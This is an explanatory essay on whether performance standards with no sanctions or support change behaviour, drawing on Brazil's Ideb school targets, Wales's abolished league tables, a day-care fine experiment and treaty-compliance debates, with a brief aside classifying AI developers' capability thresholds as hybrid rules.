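# Whether performance standards without sanctions or support change behaviour

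## What a standard without sanctions or support is

A performance standard is a level that a school, hospital or firm should reach on some measured result, by whatever means it chooses. Governments set such standards for test scores and hospital waiting times, trade associations set them for their members' pollution, and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have set comparable thresholds for the dangerous abilities of their own models. Many of these standards come with neither a penalty nor a promise of help for organisations that miss them. The dispute is over whether such a standard alone changes what people in the organisation do, and how much publicity, penalties and help each add to its effect.

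In 2007, for example, Brazil's federal government adopted an index of school quality, the Ideb, scored from 0 to 10, and the national goal for the early years of primary school became a score of 6.0 by 2021. *O algoritmo do Ideb e as metas projetadas para a Educação brasileira* (2023) recounts how statisticians used logistic regression to work back from that goal and project individual intermediate targets. A school could look up the score it was supposed to reach and the deadline for reaching it.

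The index multiplies test results (N) by a pass rate (P). Inep's *Nota Informativa do Ideb 2021* (2023), from the federal institute that calculates it, works through one school. Its pupils averaged 225.3 in mathematics and 206.47 in Portuguese. Inep rescales each mark to a ten-point range, using limits from the 1997 tests, which gives 6.31 and 5.73, and takes the mean, so N = 6.02. The school's pass rates in five grades ran from 93.8% to 97.7%, and their harmonic mean (the reciprocal of the average reciprocal) is P = 0.963. Then

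Ideb = N × P = 6.02 × 0.963 ≈ 5.8.

Suppose this school's target for 2021 was 6.0 and it missed. The Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 6.094, de 24 de abril de 2007* (2007) sets no penalty for falling short. Under the decree, municipalities and states voluntarily accept responsibility for meeting an Ideb target, and the education ministry certifies whether they have met it. The only clause on non-compliance concerns separate agreements for federal aid. The federal government provides that aid voluntarily and within budget limits, so a low score gives a municipality higher priority for aid but does not entitle it to any.

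The deadline fell in the second year of the pandemic. Inep published no 2021 index for 11,117 schools with early primary grades, about a quarter of those it counted, because fewer than 80% of their pupils had sat the tests.

### The terms, and how they combine

A *standard alone* is a performance standard with no sanction for missing it and no duty on anyone to support the units that miss it. A *unit* is any body whose performance is measured, such as a school, hospital, plant or company. A *sanction* is a formal penalty for missing the standard, such as a fine, loss of funds, dismissal or closure. *Support* is money, staff, training or expert advice for units that miss it. A standard alone may or may not come with *publicity*, the publication of each unit's results, which can damage a unit's reputation or lose it customers or votes without any formal penalty.

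Research on schools has terms for part of this. "High-stakes" accountability attaches formal rewards or sanctions to measured results, and "low-stakes" accountability does not. Brooke (2016), in *High-stakes accountability using teacher salary incentives in Brazil*, counts accountability as high-stakes when it has consequences for money or careers, beyond the symbolic effect of linking a school's name to its pupils' results. His example of low-stakes accountability is a sign outside the school showing its Ideb score.

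Every measured standard is open to *gaming*, which means raising the measured result without improving what the measure stands for. Schools can game the Ideb because P, one part of its formula, depends on pass rates, and schools decide who passes. The pass rate in Brazil's public elementary schools rose from 91.7% in 2019 to 98.4% in 2020. Inep thinks the likely cause was that schools had adjusted their promotion criteria, as the national education council had advised. Following official advice in an emergency is not gaming, but P rose without a gain in learning, and a school worried about its target could raise P in the same way without such advice.

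Sanctions and support can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations.

| | No support | Support |
|---|---|---|
| **No sanction** | Brazil's Ideb targets | South Korea's School for Improvement programme |
| **Sanction** | Florida's school voucher threat | Ceará's results-based tax transfers with technical assistance |

The table places each case by the feature that makes it useful for comparison, but most real programmes have features of more than one cell. The Korean programme, for example, sent money to low-achieving schools and did not directly penalise those that failed to improve. But the money came with stigma, and *Impact of the Simultaneous Use of the Stigmatization and Categorical School Funding* (Han and Sohn, 2020) estimates the combined effect of the two.

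Results can be published or unpublished in any of the four cells. Adding publicity as a dimension would double the table, and the cells for unpublished results would be hard to fill, because governments that measure units usually publish the results. The best-known case of a government ending publication is Wales, which abolished its school performance tables while England kept them. Burgess, Wilson and Worth, in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, used that difference to estimate the tables' effect.

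Some of the literature classifies cases differently. In *Improving Educational Quality*, Hanushek and Raymond distinguish American "report cards" from "accountability systems", which have both an aggregate measure to compare with a standard and a set of rewards and sanctions. A standard alone has the measure but not the rewards and sanctions, so it falls between their categories. Comparing report-card states with accountability states therefore mixes the effect of having a standard with the effect of enforcing it.

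### No sanction does not mean no consequence

Even when the law sets no penalty for missing a standard, a head teacher or plant manager may expect a bad result to have consequences. Customers may leave, or newspapers may print a ranking. A firm may also expect a binding rule to follow if its industry misses a voluntary standard. This expectation is known as *regulatory threat*, and the firm may act on it even if no legislator ever drafts the rule.

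In the Brazilian case, researchers have looked most closely at elections as a way the standard could change behaviour. The federal government cannot impose incentives on local schools, but most public primary schools are run by mayors, who face voters. In *Electoral impacts of uncovering public school quality*, Firpo, Pieri and Souza (2017) studied the local elections of 2008, held a few months after the second round of Ideb results. A one-point rise in a municipality's Ideb between 2005 and 2007 raised the mayor's chance of re-election by about 5 percentage points, and by more in poorer places and in places with more school-age children. One point is a large change in two years on a ten-point scale, so the effect on the typical mayor's chance of re-election was smaller.

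Boas, Hidalgo and Toral, in *Competence vs Priorities*, found nearly the opposite. In both of their designs, signals of good municipal schools reduced support for the incumbent. Only parents with children in those schools rewarded quality. They attribute this to voters who do not value education and read good schools as a sign that the mayor has neglected other services. The two results are hard to reconcile, and publishing school results may not always push politicians to improve schools. Politicians may still feel pressure to do so. *Brazil's students are back where they were in 2019*, from The Brazilian Report, describes the index as the benchmark by which people judge mayors, governors and education secretaries.

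Brooke counts ten Brazilian state governments that have, since 2000, paid school staff bonuses based on school performance scores. The federal scheme PDE-Escola, the subject of *School Management and Educational Performance*, gave priority to public elementary schools with an Ideb below the national average. The 2007 decree by itself is close to a standard without sanctions or support, but a school under it might also have had a bonus to earn, a mayor worried about votes and a federal programme offering help with its management plan.

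Standards without sanctions or support normally come with some publicity. A standard requires measuring every unit and announcing the level to reach, which lets people compare units, and a government that has paid for the measurement will be tempted to use it for other purposes. Cases where a unit knows its target, misses it, and nobody outside ever reacts probably exist mainly where results stay private. Most of the evidence on standards alone is therefore evidence on standards with some publicity, and any reading of it has to account for how much publicity there was.

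### Results, means and plans

A performance standard is one of several ways to tell an organisation what to do. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides rules by the stage of an organisation's work they apply to: planning, acting or output. Technology-based rules apply to the acting stage and prescribe equipment or steps. Performance-based rules apply to the output stage and require a result. Management-based rules apply to the planning stage and require the firm to analyse its own risks and write procedures for controlling them.

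In meat processing, a technology-based rule might require a plant to install a particular chiller, while a performance-based rule might cap the bacteria in the finished product and let the plant decide how to chill it. The US Department of Agriculture adopted a management-based rule in 1996. Under this system, called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a plant must identify the hazards at each stage of processing, find the points at which it can control them, set its own limit for each point, and plan what it will do if a limit is exceeded. It must also keep records, which federal inspectors may read.

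Coglianese has since refined the scheme into four types of rule. A rule governs either means or ends, and it addresses either a particular contributor to a problem ("micro") or the problem as a whole ("macro"). Performance-based rules are micro-ends and management-based rules are macro-means. The refined scheme adds macro-ends rules, which impose a general duty or liability, such as a duty to run a safe workplace. A general duty requires a result but sets no measured level, so it is not a performance standard in the sense used here.

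Each type suits different conditions. According to The Regulatory Review's *A System for Effective Rule Design*, prescribed means work where units face a fairly similar risk, because one instruction then fits all of them. Coglianese and Lazer recommend the management-based type where units differ greatly and regulators find the output hard to monitor. Performance standards need an output that can be measured at a tolerable cost. That condition is severe for a standard alone, because without a trustworthy measurement there is nothing to publish and nobody can tell whether a unit has missed the standard.

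The division also helps classify AI companies' commitments, which are hybrids. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability in a model at which the developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards or hold the model back. A *safety framework* is the company's published document setting out its thresholds, its tests and what it will do when a model reaches a threshold. The threshold looks like a performance standard because it refers to a measured level, but that level triggers safeguards and is not a target. Much of the rest of the framework resembles a HACCP plan, and in both the firm picks its own limits.

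### Two questions that get confused

Whether a standard alone works better than no standard is a separate question from whether adding sanctions or support makes a standard work better, but evidence on one can be mistaken for evidence on both.

Florida threatened low-performing schools with vouchers that let their pupils leave for private schools. A court ended the private-school option in 2006. *What triggers school improvement* (2023) compares schools' responses to the threat before and after the ruling, and finds that ending the option did not reduce the improvement. This does not show that a standard works without sanctions, because the court removed only one sanction, other pressures remained, and every school in the comparison still had a standard.

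If scores rise after a government introduces targets and penalties together, the penalties may have caused all of the rise or none of it, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much. If a later study finds that penalties add nothing, either the standard alone had already changed schools as much as they would change, or neither the standard nor the penalties had any effect. These explanations have opposite implications for anyone deciding whether to introduce an unenforced standard, and only a comparison with schools that had no standard can distinguish them.

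### How researchers isolate an effect

Schools with targets differ from schools without them in many other ways, and scores change over time for reasons unrelated to the targets. Three research designs deal with this, each by credibly estimating what would have happened without the targets.

In a *randomised trial*, chance decides who gets the policy. A ministry might draw lots among 200 schools, give 100 a published target, leave the other 100 as they were, and compare test scores two years later. With enough schools, the two groups will be similar on average in everything except the target. Governments seldom agree to this for national standards, which usually take effect everywhere on the same day.

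A *difference-in-differences* study compares the change over time in a group that a policy affected with the change over the same period in a group it did not. Burgess and colleagues compared the change in Welsh schools after the Welsh reform removed the tables with the change in English schools, and found that Welsh schools had become markedly less effective relative to English ones. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the policy. Researchers cannot observe this directly, but they can check whether the groups changed in parallel before the policy.

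A *regression discontinuity* study compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. If the state threatens every school that scores below a line, schools just under the line and schools just over it are nearly the same apart from the threat, so a jump in later results at the line is the threat's effect. The Florida study measured that jump in 2002–03, when the private-school voucher was in force, and again in 2007–08, when it was not, and compared the two. The design is persuasive near the line but provides little evidence about cases far from it. Because schools on both sides of the line are subject to the same standard, the design can show what a sanction, a label or a grant adds, but not whether the standard itself is better than having none.

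Studies use different tests with different scales, so researchers usually convert their results into *standard deviations*, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average:

effect size = (average with the policy − average without it) ÷ standard deviation of scores.

If pupils' marks have a standard deviation of 50 points and a policy adds 5 points, the effect size is 0.1. With bell-shaped scores, that would lift a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. School averages vary less than individual pupils' marks, so the same 5 points give a larger effect size when divided by the standard deviation of school averages.

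Some studies report effects as percentages rather than standard deviations. *Better Incentives, Better Marks*, on the Brazilian state of Ceará, reports a 12% rise in primary-school Portuguese scores where money tied to results was combined with technical assistance. A percentage change in a test score depends on where the test's designers set zero, and without the spread of scores, the 12% cannot be compared with an effect of 0.1 standard deviations from another study.

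## Why a standard alone should change nothing, and where that argument can fail

Someone who doubts that a standard alone can work might argue like this:

1. Reaching the standard is costly.
2. A unit weighs only its own costs and benefits.
3. Without sanctions, missing the standard costs the unit nothing.
4. Without support, reaching the standard gets no cheaper.
5. Therefore the unit behaves as it would have behaved without the standard.

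The conclusion does not quite follow. Under premises 3 and 4, a standard changes neither the penalty for missing it nor the effort needed to reach it. But a unit also weighs the benefit of a good result, and the premises don't rule out that announcing the standard raises that benefit. The argument therefore also needs the premise that a standard does not make a unit want the result more than it did before.

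The conclusion is also about whether a standard changes behaviour. Some units would produce the required result for their own reasons even without a standard, so the argument could be right in a country where 90% of schools meet their targets.

### The premises one at a time

Reaching a standard nearly always means giving something up. A school that wants better reading scores has to take time from other lessons or find money for tutors. If a unit can improve without giving anything up, it will normally have done so already, and the standard still changes nothing. The exception is a unit that could improve easily but has not noticed. A hospital might keep patients waiting because two departments use incompatible booking forms, and a waiting-time target might prompt someone to look for the reason.

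International law is a useful test of premise 2 because few treaties give anyone the power to force a state to comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, start from the assumption that states tend to keep their treaties anyway. Reweighing the pros and cons of every obligation takes officials time, so they follow the rule until something important changes. Ministries run on routines, and an official who wants to break a rule has to win over colleagues who would follow it by default. Officials, like other people, also feel they ought to obey the law.

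Chayes and Chayes give an example from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration wanted a space-based defence against missiles. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted such systems, and Congress insisted that testing stay within the treaty's traditional interpretation. The Defense Department set up a legal unit that conscientiously checked every proposed test against detailed internal rules. But the rules were secret and depended on design limits that outsiders might not be able to observe. Chayes and Chayes doubt that the United States would have accepted Soviet tests judged this way. The treaty constrained the programme, but the department also chose a reading of the treaty that the programme could satisfy.

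Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to comply with treaties. They think neither this claim nor its rival, that states keep treaties only when doing so benefits them, can be tested in its general form. They chose their assumption because it is more helpful to people who want to improve compliance, so it is weak evidence against premise 2. Whether premise 2 is true also depends on what counts as a benefit. It is true of almost anyone if pride and duty count, but false of many teachers and doctors if only money and power do. In the model below, pride and duty count as benefits, so the question becomes how strong such motives are.

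Premise 3 fails whenever outsiders react to a miss, whether or not the law requires it. The Soviet Union breached the ABM Treaty by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty over the radar, but it linked the dispute to progress on later arms agreements, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. Dai, a scholar of treaty compliance, points to evidence that the expectation of punishment helped to sustain some US–Soviet arms agreements that had no formal enforcement provisions. The threat of regulation works on a firm in a similar way, but outsiders won't react to a miss if none of them are watching.

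Premise 4 is harder to dispute, because an announcement supplies no staff or money. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed states to cut their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and to report how much they consumed each year. Chayes and Chayes note that four years later only about half the members had fully met the reporting duty. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help. The education scholar Richard Elmore holds that whoever demands results owes such help in return. A unit that lacks the means to meet a standard will miss it even if it wants to comply, and a fine will not supply those means.

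### The argument as a model

The premises fit into one inequality. A unit acts on the standard if

v + r + p·f ≥ c − s

Here v is the value the unit itself places on meeting the standard, and r is the effect of meeting it on the unit's reputation. A unit that misses the standard faces a penalty of size f with probability p, so the expected penalty is p·f. Reaching the standard costs c, of which support covers s.

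Suppose costs are spread evenly across units from 0 to 20. The share of units that act is then (v + r + p·f + s) ÷ 20. In the invented example below, announcing the standard raises v from 1 to 3, publicity is worth 4, missing the standard brings a one-in-five chance of a penalty of 20, and support covers 4 of the cost.

| Situation | v | r | p·f | s | Share acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No standard | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
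| Standard alone, results private | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15% |
| Standard and publicity | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 35% |
| Standard, publicity and penalty | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 55% |
| Standard, publicity and support | 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 55% |
| All of them | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 75% |

Because the results are private, r, p·f and s are all zero, and the announcement doesn't change c, so only v can change. If v had stayed at 1, the share of units meeting the standard would have stayed at 5%, as the sceptic argues. With v at 3, the share is 15%, but a third of those units would have met the standard anyway, so the effect is 10 percentage points.

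The penalty and the support each get 20 more units in every 100 to act, but at different expense. Under the penalty, the 45 units that still do not act each face an expected loss of 4. Support paid to all 55 units that act costs 220, of which 140 goes to the 35 that would have acted without it. If the government could identify the 20 units that needed help, it would spend only 80.

These results depend heavily on the even spread of costs. If costs ran from 12 to 20 instead, the measures in the first five rows would not move any units, because none of their totals exceeds 11. All the measures together would reach 15 and move 37.5% of units. A researcher who tested penalties without support, or support without penalties, would find no effect in such a population, but would be wrong to conclude that the measure was useless.

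The model also assumes that a unit can earn r or escape f only by doing the real work. Units can instead game the measure, which is easier, and what economists call multitask incentives can draw effort away from unmeasured work.

### What could raise v

A unit may learn something new from a standard. A head teacher who believed her pupils did as well as could be expected may discover that the target for schools like hers is well above their score. But most of that information comes from the measurement, which a government could publish or send to schools without setting a target. The target adds a judgement of how good is good enough. That judgement may raise v for a unit below the line, but it may also give a unit already above the line a reason to relax.

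The best-known psychological evidence concerns goal-setting theory, developed by Edwin Locke and Gary Latham. The theory holds that people with a specific, difficult goal usually perform better than people told only to do their best. A goal directs attention to the task and encourages people to persist. It works best when they accept it, can reach it and get feedback on their progress, and its effect tends to be weaker on complex tasks.

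Much of this evidence comes from individuals and small groups doing tasks they largely controlled. Each of the theory's conditions is harder to meet in a school. The head may accept a target that the teachers regard as the ministry's business. The result depends partly on the pupils and their families, and a school under Brazil's Ideb gets its score only every second year. The experiments also involved some outside pressure, since a person given a goal usually knows that an experimenter or a supervisor will look at the result. Goal-setting research makes it plausible that a target can raise v for somebody who adopts it as their own, but it provides little evidence of how often an organisation does so.

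Professional norms could do more in an organisation, because they reach many of its staff at once. If surgeons come to regard a certain infection rate as the mark of competent work, those at a hospital that exceeds it will be ashamed, even if nobody outside the hospital sees the figure. People who helped to write a standard may feel this most. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), when many of the officials at its meetings had drafted its rules and would have found a violation personally embarrassing. Teachers would not have this reason for embarrassment over a target that a ministry calculated and sent to them.

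Norms also spread by imitation. DiMaggio and Powell (1983) argue that organisations in highly structured fields often become more alike as they try to deal rationally with uncertainty. Once leading hospitals organise themselves around a waiting-time target, others may follow without being ordered to. But they may copy the committees and policy documents without reducing waiting times.

### Adopting a policy without changing the practice

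*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the classic account of how this happens. Organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society expects them, and adopting them brings legitimacy and resources. But structures that bring legitimacy may not suit the daily work. The paper argues that such organisations loosen their internal coordination and control, and their formal structures become "decoupled" from what staff actually do. A hospital might appoint a waiting-times officer and write an improvement plan but run its clinics exactly as before, and managers who checked closely would only expose the gap.

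In the model, decoupling lets a unit earn the reputational reward r without bearing c, the cost of the real work. Suppose that writing a policy costs 1 and that outsiders, who cannot see results, give the full reward of 4 for it. Every unit will then adopt a policy, while the share that does the real work stays at 15%. A performance standard is less open to this than a promise to have a plan, because published results can show that a unit with a policy still falls short. This protection depends on accurate measurement, so it is weak where units measure themselves. If nothing is published, a unit has little to gain from pretending.

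### How a penalty can displace a norm

So far the model has added a penalty to v as if the two were independent. A field experiment in Israel suggests that they may not be. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The contract set closing time at four o'clock but specified no consequence for parents who came late. When they did, a teacher had to wait with the child. This arrangement was close to a standard alone, except that it applied to individual parents.

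The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. Parents who came ten or more minutes late paid 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, on top of a monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. At the start of week 17 the centres withdrew the fine without explanation.

| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine at six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (fine withdrawn) |
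|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Before the fine, the six centres had about 34 children and eight late pick-ups a week each, so parents were late roughly one time in twenty. They nearly always came by four even though nobody enforced the rule, but the experiment cannot show how often they would have done so without it.

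Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations. In the first, parents did not know before the fine what would happen if they were late too often, and the centre might have excluded the child. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that the worst outcome was a small charge. If this is right, a vague fear of sanctions had kept parents punctual, and the four o'clock rule was never quite a standard alone. In the second, parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they should not abuse, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. In that case v had kept parents punctual, and the fine destroyed it. To explain why lateness stayed high after week 17, the second account needs a further norm, "once a commodity, always a commodity". Gneezy and Rustichini say that their data cannot refute either explanation.

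The model can reproduce the pattern. With a standard and publicity, v = 3, r = 4 and 35% of units act. If a small expected penalty of 1 is added and reduces v to zero, the total falls from 7 to 5 and the share acting falls to 25%. If the government then withdraws the penalty and v does not recover, the share falls to 20%. A penalty reduces the share acting whenever it lowers v (or r) by more than the expected penalty, p·f. An expected penalty of 4 would have outweighed the same loss and raised the share to 40%. Gneezy and Rustichini likewise accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

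A study of ten day-care centres is weak evidence about hospitals and firms. A manager who may lose her job over a target is unlikely to see dismissal as a fee for missing it. The finding applies best to small penalties where people were already behaving well out of obligation.

### Lack of capacity, or undemanding promises

Scholars of international law have argued for decades over why states keep or break agreements that nobody enforces, a debate that also applies to standards alone. Chayes and Chayes think states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to do what it promised, or the change takes longer than the treaty allowed. Their remedies are clearer rules, technical and financial help, and patience. They also think full compliance is the wrong thing to ask for. American drivers average perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit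 on interstate highways, and most communities accept this. A standard that most units miss may still have changed their behaviour.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties. Even Hans Morgenthau, who explained states' conduct by power and interest, conceded this, according to Simmons's review of the research. But Downs and colleagues dispute the inference that enforcement matters little. They imagine a school-board member who has cut orchestra rehearsals. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to join, and they avoid promises they expect to break.

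On this view, the important feature of an agreement is its *depth*, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that both start with tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating by suspending their agreement. The threat of a two-period suspension can sustain a 5% tariff cut. Even the threat of permanent suspension cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal as cuts deepen.

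A similar relation holds in the simpler model above. If a stricter standard doubles every unit's cost, so that costs run from 0 to 40, the standard alone still moves v to 3, but only 7.5% of units act. Keeping the share at 55% would take incentives and support worth 22 instead of 11.

The two sides interpret some of the same cases differently, such as the Montreal Protocol. Chayes and Chayes attribute missing reports under the protocol to a lack of capacity. Downs and colleagues cite research suggesting that the protocol mostly formalized cuts in CFCs that polluters were already prepared to make. Both can be right, since one claim is about reporting and the other is about emissions.

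The capacity explanation fits fishing agreements less well. Until the mid-1990s, states often broke the weakly enforced rules of eleven international fisheries commissions. Frequent violators included rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets but saw little reason to restrain them while others overfished. The Mediterranean Plan, an agreement against marine pollution, had minimal targets and no enforcement, and pollution rose. It is closer to a standard alone than most treaties are, but nobody knows how much pollution there would have been without it.

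Oil tankers began to comply with pollution rules when the sanctions became stronger, but the type of rule changed at the same time. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, and actual discharges were three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. However, the new rules had replaced a performance standard with a technology-based one, and an inspector can see a ballast tank in port far more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. We therefore cannot tell from this case how much of the improvement came from the threat of detention.

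Applied to schools, hospitals and firms, the two positions lead to different expectations of a standard with neither help nor penalty.

| | Chayes and Chayes | Downs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which units miss it | Those that lack means or cannot tell what it requires | Those that gain by missing it, including well-resourced ones |
| If the standard becomes stricter | More misses at first, fewer as units adapt | More misses for as long as penalties stay the same |
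| What support would add | Much | Little among units that already have the means |
| What a penalty would add | Little | Much, if the standard is demanding |

The two sides largely agree that capable units will meet easy standards and that units with no capacity will miss demanding ones. They disagree about units that could meet a clear and demanding standard but would find it expensive. Chayes and Chayes would expect most of these units to move towards the standard in time, whereas Downs and colleagues would expect most to stay where they are.

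The selection argument is strongest where units write or vote on their own targets, as members of a trade association may do. It is weaker for a school whose target comes from a ministry's formula, because the school could not choose an easy target, although the ministry may have chosen one for it.

Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation between states than enforcement and dispute settlement together. In the model, these changes lower c or raise v, and either can make a demanding standard achievable without a penalty. Their practical objection is that a government can set the size of a fine or grant, but little is known about how to change what people value.

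## School targets and results published with no penalty attached

Brazil's Ideb index is close to a performance standard without sanctions or support, and its results now span twenty years. The federal government set targets for schools, municipalities and states for every second year from 2007 to 2021, and Boas and colleagues note that it never revised them. The federal government cannot penalise a mayor whose schools miss their targets. Fernandes and Gremaud (2020), in *Avaliação educacional em larga escala e accountability*, call this "weak accountability", in which any pressure on schools has to come from the community.

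According to Boas and colleagues, the index multiplies test scores by pass rates in order to remove two temptations: passing every child automatically, and holding weak pupils back to raise the test average. Some algebra suggests that the formula removes the second temptation better than the first. Take a simplified school whose pupils would average A on the test if all of them reached the tested grade. The school holds back a share k of them, who would have averaged w. The others then average (A − kw) ÷ (1 − k), and the pass rate is 1 − k, so

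Ideb = [(A − kw) ÷ (1 − k)] × (1 − k) = A − kw.

If A is 5 and the weakest tenth of pupils would have averaged 3, holding them back raises the test average to 5.2 but lowers the index to 4.7. Holding pupils back lowers the index whenever they would have scored above zero. So passing a pupil who has learned very little raises the index, unless easy promotion makes pupils work less. The effect on the real index is less exact, because the index averages pass rates over several grades and pupils who repeat a year take the test later.

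### Twenty years of Brazilian targets

The institute that calculates the index released the 2025 results on 5 August 2026. Todos Pela Educação (2026), a Brazilian education organisation, compared the public school results with those from earlier rounds.

| Stage | 2005 | 2023 | 2025 | National target for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early primary | 3.6 | 5.7 | 6.1 | Now exceeded |
| Later primary | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5.0 | Still missed |
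| Upper secondary | 3.1 | 4.1 | 4.3 | Still missed |

The last column follows Correio Braziliense's *Educação avança, mas há muito a melhorar* (2026). O Popular gives a target of 4.9 for upper secondary schools, so they are 0.6 points short four years after the deadline. They gained 1.2 points in twenty years, and at that pace they would need about ten more years to reach the target.

Every stage has improved, but part of the improvement comes from pass rates. In later primary, between 2023 and 2025, the test component rose from 5.1 to 5.2 and the pass-rate component from 0.93 to 0.96. Had the pass rate stayed at 0.93, the index would have risen by about 0.09 instead of 0.25, so pass rates account for roughly three-fifths of the gain. Passing more children is a benefit in a country where many used to repeat years, but it doesn't mean they are learning more. In early primary, the test component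 rose from 5.9 to 6.2, and the average fifth-grader reached the "adequate" level in mathematics for the first time. Todos Pela Educação concedes that part of the progress on Brazil's own tests has not yet appeared as consistent improvement on international ones.

These results don't show what effect the targets had, because the targets applied to the whole country at once, during two decades in which governments also spent more on schools and, in Todos Pela Educação's view, managed them better. The results do show that a published target is not enough by itself. Later primary schools had the same formula, kind of publicity and deadline as early primary schools, yet they remain below their 2021 target, with no formal consequence. Upper secondary is a weaker comparison because, for much of the period, the test that gave individual schools their scores covered only the fifth and ninth grades.

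A sharper test would use a regression discontinuity design to compare the later scores of municipalities that just missed their targets with those of municipalities that just met them. Boas and colleagues use this cut-off to study elections but don't examine later school results. They do check whether many municipalities scored just above their targets and few just below, as would be expected if municipalities had strained or cheated to meet them, and they find no such clustering. This makes widespread last-minute manipulation unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a general effort to improve, because a mayor can't control a test average to a decimal place.

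Another difficulty is that chance affects whether a school meets its target. *Volatility of proficiency results*, which uses national tests and those of the state of Minas Gerais, finds that school averages swing sharply around their trend, enough to make a target noticeably easier or harder to meet. A head teacher whose school narrowly misses may reasonably blame a weak year group. The school will then tend to do better in the next round whatever she does, because an unusually bad year is rarely followed by another. Anyone who followed only the schools that missed would see many of them recover and might credit the target for the improvement.

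A low score can also bring a school into PDE-Escola, the federal school-management programme. Araújo, Sobreira and colleagues found that the programme had no satisfactory effect on pupils' test scores.

### Whether voters punish a miss

If a missed municipal target hurts anyone, it is probably the mayor. Municipalities taught 83% of pupils in public primary schools in 2018, and in recent election years the results have come out about a month before the vote. Newspapers report who met the target, and searches for "Ideb" rise sharply.

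Boas and colleagues compared 1,770 cases from the 2008, 2012 and 2016 elections in which a municipality's score was within about 0.39 points of its target. Meeting the target lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by an estimated 8.5 percentage points. The estimate stays negative with wider or narrower bands, but for many of them the margin of error includes zero. *Does Information on School Quality Affect Voting?* (Dias 2017) summarises an earlier study with a similar design that found no effect on support for the mayor. Neither result gives mayors an electoral reason to aim at the target itself.

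Firpo and colleagues had found that mayors gained when the index rose, and the difference in design partly explains the disagreement. They compared places where schools had improved more with places where they had improved less, but a mayor who improves schools may also mend roads and run better clinics. Dias objects that such a comparison lacks a control group. Municipalities just above and just below the target, by contrast, have almost equal records and differ in whether they are announced to have passed or failed. A mayor might well gain votes from better schools even if the announcement has no effect.

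Many Brazilians vote in school buildings, so Dias could compare votes at different schools within the same municipality. Some schools received no score because they were rural, had fewer than 20 pupils in the tested grade, or had fewer than ten who took the tests. For mayors who stood in both 2004 and 2008, before and after the first scores came out, she compared the change in their vote at schools with and without a score. Where the school did well, the mayor's share rose by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on how she defined doing well. At schools in the bottom fifth, it fell by about 2 points. *Voting for Quality?* (Dias and Ferraz, 2019), a later version of the study, reports a gain of 2.14 points in the top fifth and a loss of 1.54 points in the bottom fifth. These effects are small, but they could decide a close race.

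People who vote at a school are more likely than others to know its pupils, so the pattern fits the results of a field experiment by Boas and colleagues. They surveyed 3,200 voters in Pernambuco and gave a random subset a flyer ranking their municipality on a national literacy test. The flyer turned parents of municipal pupils against mayors of badly ranked municipalities, but it turned other voters against mayors of well-ranked ones. In the same survey, voters ranked school quality sixth among local problems, behind health, crime, jobs, drought and sanitation.

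So the electoral penalty for a bad school is small and local, and there may be none for a missed municipal target. None of these studies examines whether a mayor's fear of losing votes leads to changes in the classroom.

### Wales without its tables

Unlike Brazil, which introduced publicity at the same time as its other changes, Wales removed publicity and left most other things as they were. In July 2001 the new devolved Welsh government announced that it would not publish that year's school performance tables, known as league tables. Welsh pupils continued to sit GCSEs, the exams taken at about 16, and England continued to publish its tables.

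Burgess (2011), in *Abolishing school league tables in Wales*, summarises his study with Wilson and Worth. They paired each Welsh secondary school with a similar English one, based on factors including pupils' earlier attainment, neighbourhood poverty and school funding. They compared how much progress pupils made in each pair before and after Wales abolished the tables in 2001. On average, Welsh pupils lost about two GCSE grades, the equivalent of a D instead of a B in one subject. Burgess likens this to raising class size from 30 to 38. Before the reform, pupils in the two countries had been gaining five good GCSE passes at very similar rates, which supports the assumption that their results would otherwise have moved in parallel.

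The quarter of Welsh schools with the strongest intakes, measured by earlier attainment or by low poverty, showed no effect, while the schools with the poorest and lowest-attaining pupils fell furthest behind. This pattern helps to answer the objection that something else went wrong in Wales after devolution, because a general failure of Welsh policy should have hurt schools with strong intakes too. Another policy that harmed only schools with weak intakes would still fit the evidence, and that is hard to rule out with one reform in one country.

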